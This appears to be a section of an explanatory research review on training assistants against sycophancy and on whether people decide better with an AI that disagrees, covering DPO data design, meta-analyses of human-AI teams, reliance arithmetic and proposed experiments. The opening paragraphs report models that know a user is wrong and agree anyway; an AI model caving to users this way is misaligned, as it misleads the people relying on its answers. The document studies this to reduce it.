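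Equal numbers of right and wrong users aren't always best for training. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) makes two DPO pairs from each trivia question, one in which the user suggests the right answer and one in which the user suggests a wrong one. This keeps the model from learning to disagree every time. But the user is then right half the time, whatever the question, so the best strategy is to ignore the user's opinion. If real users are right in 70% of comparable cases, the dataset should match that rate, or the model will learn to give their opinions too little weight.

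The same reasoning suggests how to include expertise in the training data. With the earlier figures of 90% for pharmacists and 60% for other users, the pharmacists should be right in 450 of 500 examples and the others in 300 of 500. The model could then learn that a job title is useful evidence but not proof. If every expert in the data were right, the model would learn to give in to anyone who claimed a qualification.

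The examples should also include several wordings of each challenge, and some users who are friendly and some who are sad, since warmth training did the most harm when users were sad. The developer should keep some wordings and subjects out of training and use them to measure the cave rate and correction rate together. These tests should use full-length replies and check the results against the break-even point. Shapira and colleagues varied the quality of sources when testing models, but an experiment is still needed to find out whether training on varied expertise improves a model's judgement.

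## Whether people decide better with an assistant that disagrees

Training changes what an assistant says, but users still decide whether to follow it. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts. To find out whether disagreement helps, researchers therefore need to measure the decisions people make with the assistant and compare them with what would have happened otherwise.

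### Two standards for judging the pair

A full experiment produces three scores: one for the person alone, one for the AI alone and one for both together. Augmentation means that the pair does better than the person alone. Complementarity is harder to achieve, because the pair has to do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

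| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people with both tasks, but people using it did better than the AI alone only on the bird task. On the hotel reviews, they would have done better by copying all of the AI's answers.

Augmentation is the right standard when a person has to make the decision, such as for legal or safety reasons. If the AI could decide alone, augmentation isn't enough to justify involving a person, because it can occur even when the AI would do better alone.

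### What the experiments find on average

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each result to an effect size, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary, with a small correction for small samples. If people working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.64 would mean that they average 76.4 with the AI.

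The same researchers have since built an automated successor limited to generative AI, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) describe in *AutoAnalysis*. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

| | 2024 synthesis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
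| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two would alone. The −0.35 figure comes from only 171 results because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. The other 91% can't show whether the person improved on the AI's performance or made it worse.

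Both syntheses looked for moderators, which are study features associated with larger or smaller effects. In the 2024 synthesis, the strongest moderator was whether the person or the AI did better alone. Pairs outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Pairs also did worse than their better member when choosing from a fixed set of options (−0.27). They did slightly better than that member when creating something, such as a text or an image (0.19), though this difference could be due to chance.

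In the 2026 results, people gained most from AI where it was stronger than they were. Results were better by both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. Augmentation was greater with explanations, which had made no clear difference in 2024. These features overlap, so none of these associations establishes a cause. For example, researchers may divide the work mainly on tasks that divide easily.

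The averages are also a poor guide to any particular assistant. More than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies, such as their tasks and participants, rather than chance. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, so it lags behind current models. The pattern of its augmentation results suggests that small studies may exaggerate the benefit.

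AI agents did nearly all the work for *AutoAnalysis*. They found 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the papers, and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different family of models, mostly agreed with the first, but two models can misread a paper in the same way. The 2024 synthesis offers some reassurance, because people carried it out on an almost entirely different set of studies and found the same pattern.

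### Why a pair falls short of its better member

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes/no questions and a person on 70%, and they make their mistakes independently. Out of 1,000 questions, both are right on 630 and both are wrong on 30. They disagree on the other 340, where the AI is right on 270 and the person on 70. If the AI speaks up every time, the person receives 270 good contradictions and 70 bad ones. Rejecting a good one is under-reliance, and accepting a bad one is over-reliance. If the person accepts a share *h* of the good ones and *f* of the bad ones, the number of right final answers is

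630 + 270*h* + 70(1 − *f*)

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the same formula and estimate both shares from ten datasets, which contain more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfake videos. People accepted only 34% of good contradictions and 20% of bad ones. The table applies those rates to the example:

| How the person responds | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Right out of 1,000 |
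|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 700 |
| As in the ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 778 |
| Accepts half at random | 50% | 50% | 800 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 900 |
| Distinguishes fairly well | 90% | 40% | 915 |
| Distinguishes perfectly | 100% | 0% | 970 |

With an assistant that always gave way, this person would get 700 answers right, so contradiction adds 78 right answers even though the person rejects most of the good advice. The pair still gets 122 fewer right than the AI alone. The person loses 178 right answers through under-reliance and only 14 through over-reliance, so a warning not to trust the AI too much would probably make this person less accurate.

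The person and the AI together do better than the person alone when the person accepts more good contradictions than bad ones. They do better than the AI alone only when the person rejects more bad contradictions than good ones. The second condition is much harder to meet here because there are nearly four times as many good contradictions as bad ones. Someone who rejected all 70 bad ones would still have to reject fewer than 70 of the 270 good ones.

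Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that these two conditions are exactly what complementarity requires, provided the person never changes an answer the AI agrees with. They also examined seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and made a final decision. Three showed complementarity. In the largest of them, endoscopists judging video clips of the bowel were right 77% of the time alone and 80% with an AI that was right 73% of the time.

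In the other four studies, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the doctors were wrong more often than right when they overruled it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. But their own counts show that these doctors overruled the AI too often. In a study of knee scans, radiologists rejected the AI's advice 238 times when it was right and they were wrong, and accepted wrong advice only 21 times when they had been right. In all four studies, doctors rejected good advice about six to eleven times as often as they accepted bad advice.

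Berger and colleagues propose that when a person and the AI disagree, a second person should decide without the AI's influence. In the example, a second person who is also right 70% of the time would raise the pair's 778 right answers to 868. On all ten real datasets, this procedure beat ordinary AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The gain was smaller than in the example partly because people make some of the same mistakes as the AI. When the AI was wrong in a dispute, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. The procedure also needs a second person in 22–49% of cases, which few chat users could arrange.

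People don't always under-rely on AI advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players answered a question, saw answers from two AI teammates and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen AI teammate's 59.4%, but the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Always choosing the correct AI answer when there was one would have scored 77.6%. Players who were wrong failed to adopt a correct AI answer in only 3.9% of cases. But about half the time they had no answer of their own or weren't confident in it, which makes advice much easier to take. When one AI backed the players' wrong answer and the other was right, the failure rate rose to 64.5%. The question writers had targeted the weaknesses of AI models that are now old, so the teams had more room to improve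 on the AI than most users would have today.

### When a pair can beat both members

Choosing between a person's answer and an AI's can give better results than relying on either alone only if the two make different mistakes and there is some sign of who is right when they disagree.

Error correlation measures how far their mistakes fall on the same questions. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent. The table shows its effect in the example, with the AI still right on 90% and the person on 70%:

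| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only the person right | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 97.0% |
| 0.3 | 71 | 29 | 92.9% |
| 0.51 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |

At 0.51, the person gets wrong every question that the AI gets wrong, so choosing between their answers can't beat the AI alone.

When a person and an AI make different mistakes, having both answers helps only if something indicates which one to follow. With independent errors, the AI is right in 270 disagreements and the person in 70, which gives odds of 3.9 to 1 in the AI's favor. The person's answer is therefore the better choice only when there is a sign that is more than 3.9 times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Suppose the AI reports low confidence in 60% of the disagreements where it is wrong and 10% of those where it is right. Rejecting its low-confidence answers gains 42 right answers and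 loses 27, for a total of 915. If it reported low confidence in only 30% of the disagreements where it is wrong, rejecting those answers would gain 21 and lose 27, so the person should ignore the signal.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to turn these two conditions into exact bounds. They argue that no rule for combining answers and confidence can produce complementarity once error correlation passes a threshold. They tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average, and pairs above it gained 0.3%, which could be due to chance. Gains were also larger when the two partners differed more in metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

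The general pattern is plausible, but a developer shouldn't rely on the formulas. The simple version of the threshold, roughly equal to the partners' accuracy, applies only when both are close to guessing. It implies that more accurate partners can tolerate more shared error, but according to the paper's explanation, near-perfect partners need almost none. Another formula, for a pair's best accuracy, gives 75% for two independent people guessing at random on yes/no questions, even though no way of combining two random guesses can be right more than half the time.

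The bounds also don't account for conversation, in which a pair can reach an answer that neither had at first, as Gor and colleagues' trivia teams sometimes did.

Larger groups can also benefit when their members make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than people or models alone, because their errors partly cancelled out.

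### Equally accurate AIs with better confidence

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the effect of metacognitive sensitivity directly. They showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 rounds, so they could judge how well the AI's confidence predicted whether it was right.

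Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs. The table gives sensitivity as AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People using the first AI did about as well as if they had copied it every time. The fourth AI was no more accurate than the first, but people using it did 12 points better than if they had copied it. The fifth AI was no better at the task than the people it advised, but it led to better decisions than any of the first three because people could tell when to ignore it.

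People still didn't use the confidence perfectly. Someone who followed the fourth AI whenever it was right and otherwise relied on their own 53% accuracy would have scored about 84%. Real assistants' stated confidence also falls well short of 0.99. The best figure in the earlier comparisons was about 0.85, between the second and third AIs in the table, and many were lower. Chat users seldom learn the right answer after each exchange, so they would find it harder to learn what an assistant's confidence means.

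In Li and Steyvers' theory, sensitivity doesn't matter when the person is only guessing. Someone who is guessing should follow the AI whatever its confidence, so the most accurate AI is the best partner.

### Managing stock with an algorithm and a language model

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found complementarity in a task closer to real work than the dot task. In a classroom game, 69 participants decided how much stock to order in each period for three products. They lost sales if they ordered too little and paid for storage if they ordered too much. A standard algorithm recommended an order. In some conditions, a language model received that recommendation and produced its own, with reasons.

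| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the algorithm | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the algorithm | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by both | 0.534 |
| Language model, with occasional guidance from the person | 0.464 |

The score is a standardised measure of profit. People advised by both the algorithm and the language model did 10.2% better than the stronger of two comparisons, which were people advised only by the algorithm and the language model without a person. The result therefore shows what a language model adds to an existing tool.

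Participants improved on the language model by noticing sudden changes in demand, expecting seasonal ones, and spotting orders that had never arrived. The model could do all of this, but it sometimes missed what a person caught. People who could only guide the model every four periods did no better than the model alone, so when and how a person can intervene seems to matter.

People using an AI can score higher on average than both people alone and the AI alone, even if no one beats both their own solo score and the AI's. Suppose two players would score 60 and 100 alone, and the AI scores 80. If the weaker player copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, their average rises from 80 to 90, although the weaker player only matches the AI and the stronger one scores the same as they would have alone.

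Baek and colleagues couldn't measure whether each participant gained from working with the AI, because nobody played the same product both with and without the language model, so they compared the two groups' scores. For example, if 80% of people would score 0.5 or less using the better of their own play and the AI's, but only 40% of people working with the AI do, at least 40% must have gained from the combination. They estimated this way that at least 30–60% of participants gained, depending on the product. But the estimate uses the largest gap between two groups of about 23 people, which tends to be above zero even when the groups don't really differ. The average individual gain was clear for only one of the three products.

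### When the AI is nearly always better

There is much less room for complementarity as models improve. If the AI in the earlier example were right on 99% of questions instead of 90%, there would be 297 good contradictions and only 7 bad ones. Even a person who caught every bad one would have to reject fewer than 7 of the good ones to be more accurate than the AI alone, so the safest policy for accuracy would be to accept every contradiction.

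Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *Confirmation bias* that people struggled to improve on the answers of even a much weaker model. They gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to an old GPT model, which was right 75% of the time when asked directly. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not clearly help overall.

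Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model had done better than either people or the model alone. Much of that success may have come from people answering when they already knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This works only as long as people can answer some questions that the model can't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

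One reply is that people will always know some things the assistant doesn't. Campagner and colleagues borrow the psychologist Paul Meehl's term "broken leg" cases for the rare occasions when a person can see that an algorithm is wrong. A formula may correctly predict that someone goes to the cinema every week, but an observer who knows the person has just broken a leg can make a better prediction for that week. This is a good reason to keep the user involved but a weaker reason to let the user overrule the assistant, because a user who knows about the leg can usually mention it, and the assistant can then correct its answer. Overruling is most useful when the user can't put the information into words or the assistant fails to account for it.

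Another reply is that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can answer for a decision legally and ethically, as Berger and colleagues note. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. These considerations can rule out leaving decisions to the AI, though they don't make the person's decisions more accurate. The practical question is then how much the assistant helps the person who has to decide, and it can help a great deal without achieving complementarity.

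Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that complementarity is too narrow to be the main standard. It compares a user and assistant working together only with each working alone, so a pair that is right 40% of the time passes if its members manage 30% and 35%. It leaves out fairness, accountability and the time that the extra accuracy takes. It can also be measured only once the right answers are known, so it can't help a user decide whether to accept a particular contradiction. Ferrario and colleagues would treat a record of complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable.

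Accuracy is also a limited standard, because it can't settle questions that depend on what the user wants, such as whether to open a bakery.

### How few studies vary disagreement

Most of these experiments compare people who get AI advice with people who don't. The advice sometimes agrees with the person and sometimes contradicts them, so the results combine the effects of both. The advice is also usually fixed in advance, while a chat assistant can back down when the user objects. Neither synthesis reports results separately by how willing the assistant was to disagree.

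Some studies come closer to testing this. Noti and Chen varied when people received advice, but not whether the adviser held its position. PRAIM studied alerts that contradicted radiologists, but didn't assign them at random. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) varied disagreement among several AI advisers. When the advisers were divided, people kept more of their own right answers, but they also relied less on the majority. Their decisions weren't reliably more accurate than when the advisers agreed, and on some tasks they were less accurate.

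Other researchers have asked an AI to play devil's advocate, arguing against whatever the group prefers. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which this improved risk predictions under some conditions. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) found that AI counterarguments made some junior members feel less alone in disagreeing, but it measured how people rated the decision, not whether the decision was right. A devil's advocate objects even when it has no good reason to, so even a clear benefit wouldn't show that it helps for an assistant to disagree only when it has good reason.

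A direct test would randomly assign people to one of three versions of the same model. The first would defer to the user whenever they had a view, the second would state its answer and hold to it, and the third would weigh its own reliability against the user's. Users would record their own answer before seeing the assistant's, and the questions would include many that users get right and the assistant gets wrong.

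Such a test could detect augmentation with a fairly small sample. It would need about 470 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 78% accuracy from 70%. Detecting the gain over the AI alone in the example with fairly good judgement, from 90% to 91.5%, would take about 5,800 decisions in each group for the same chance.
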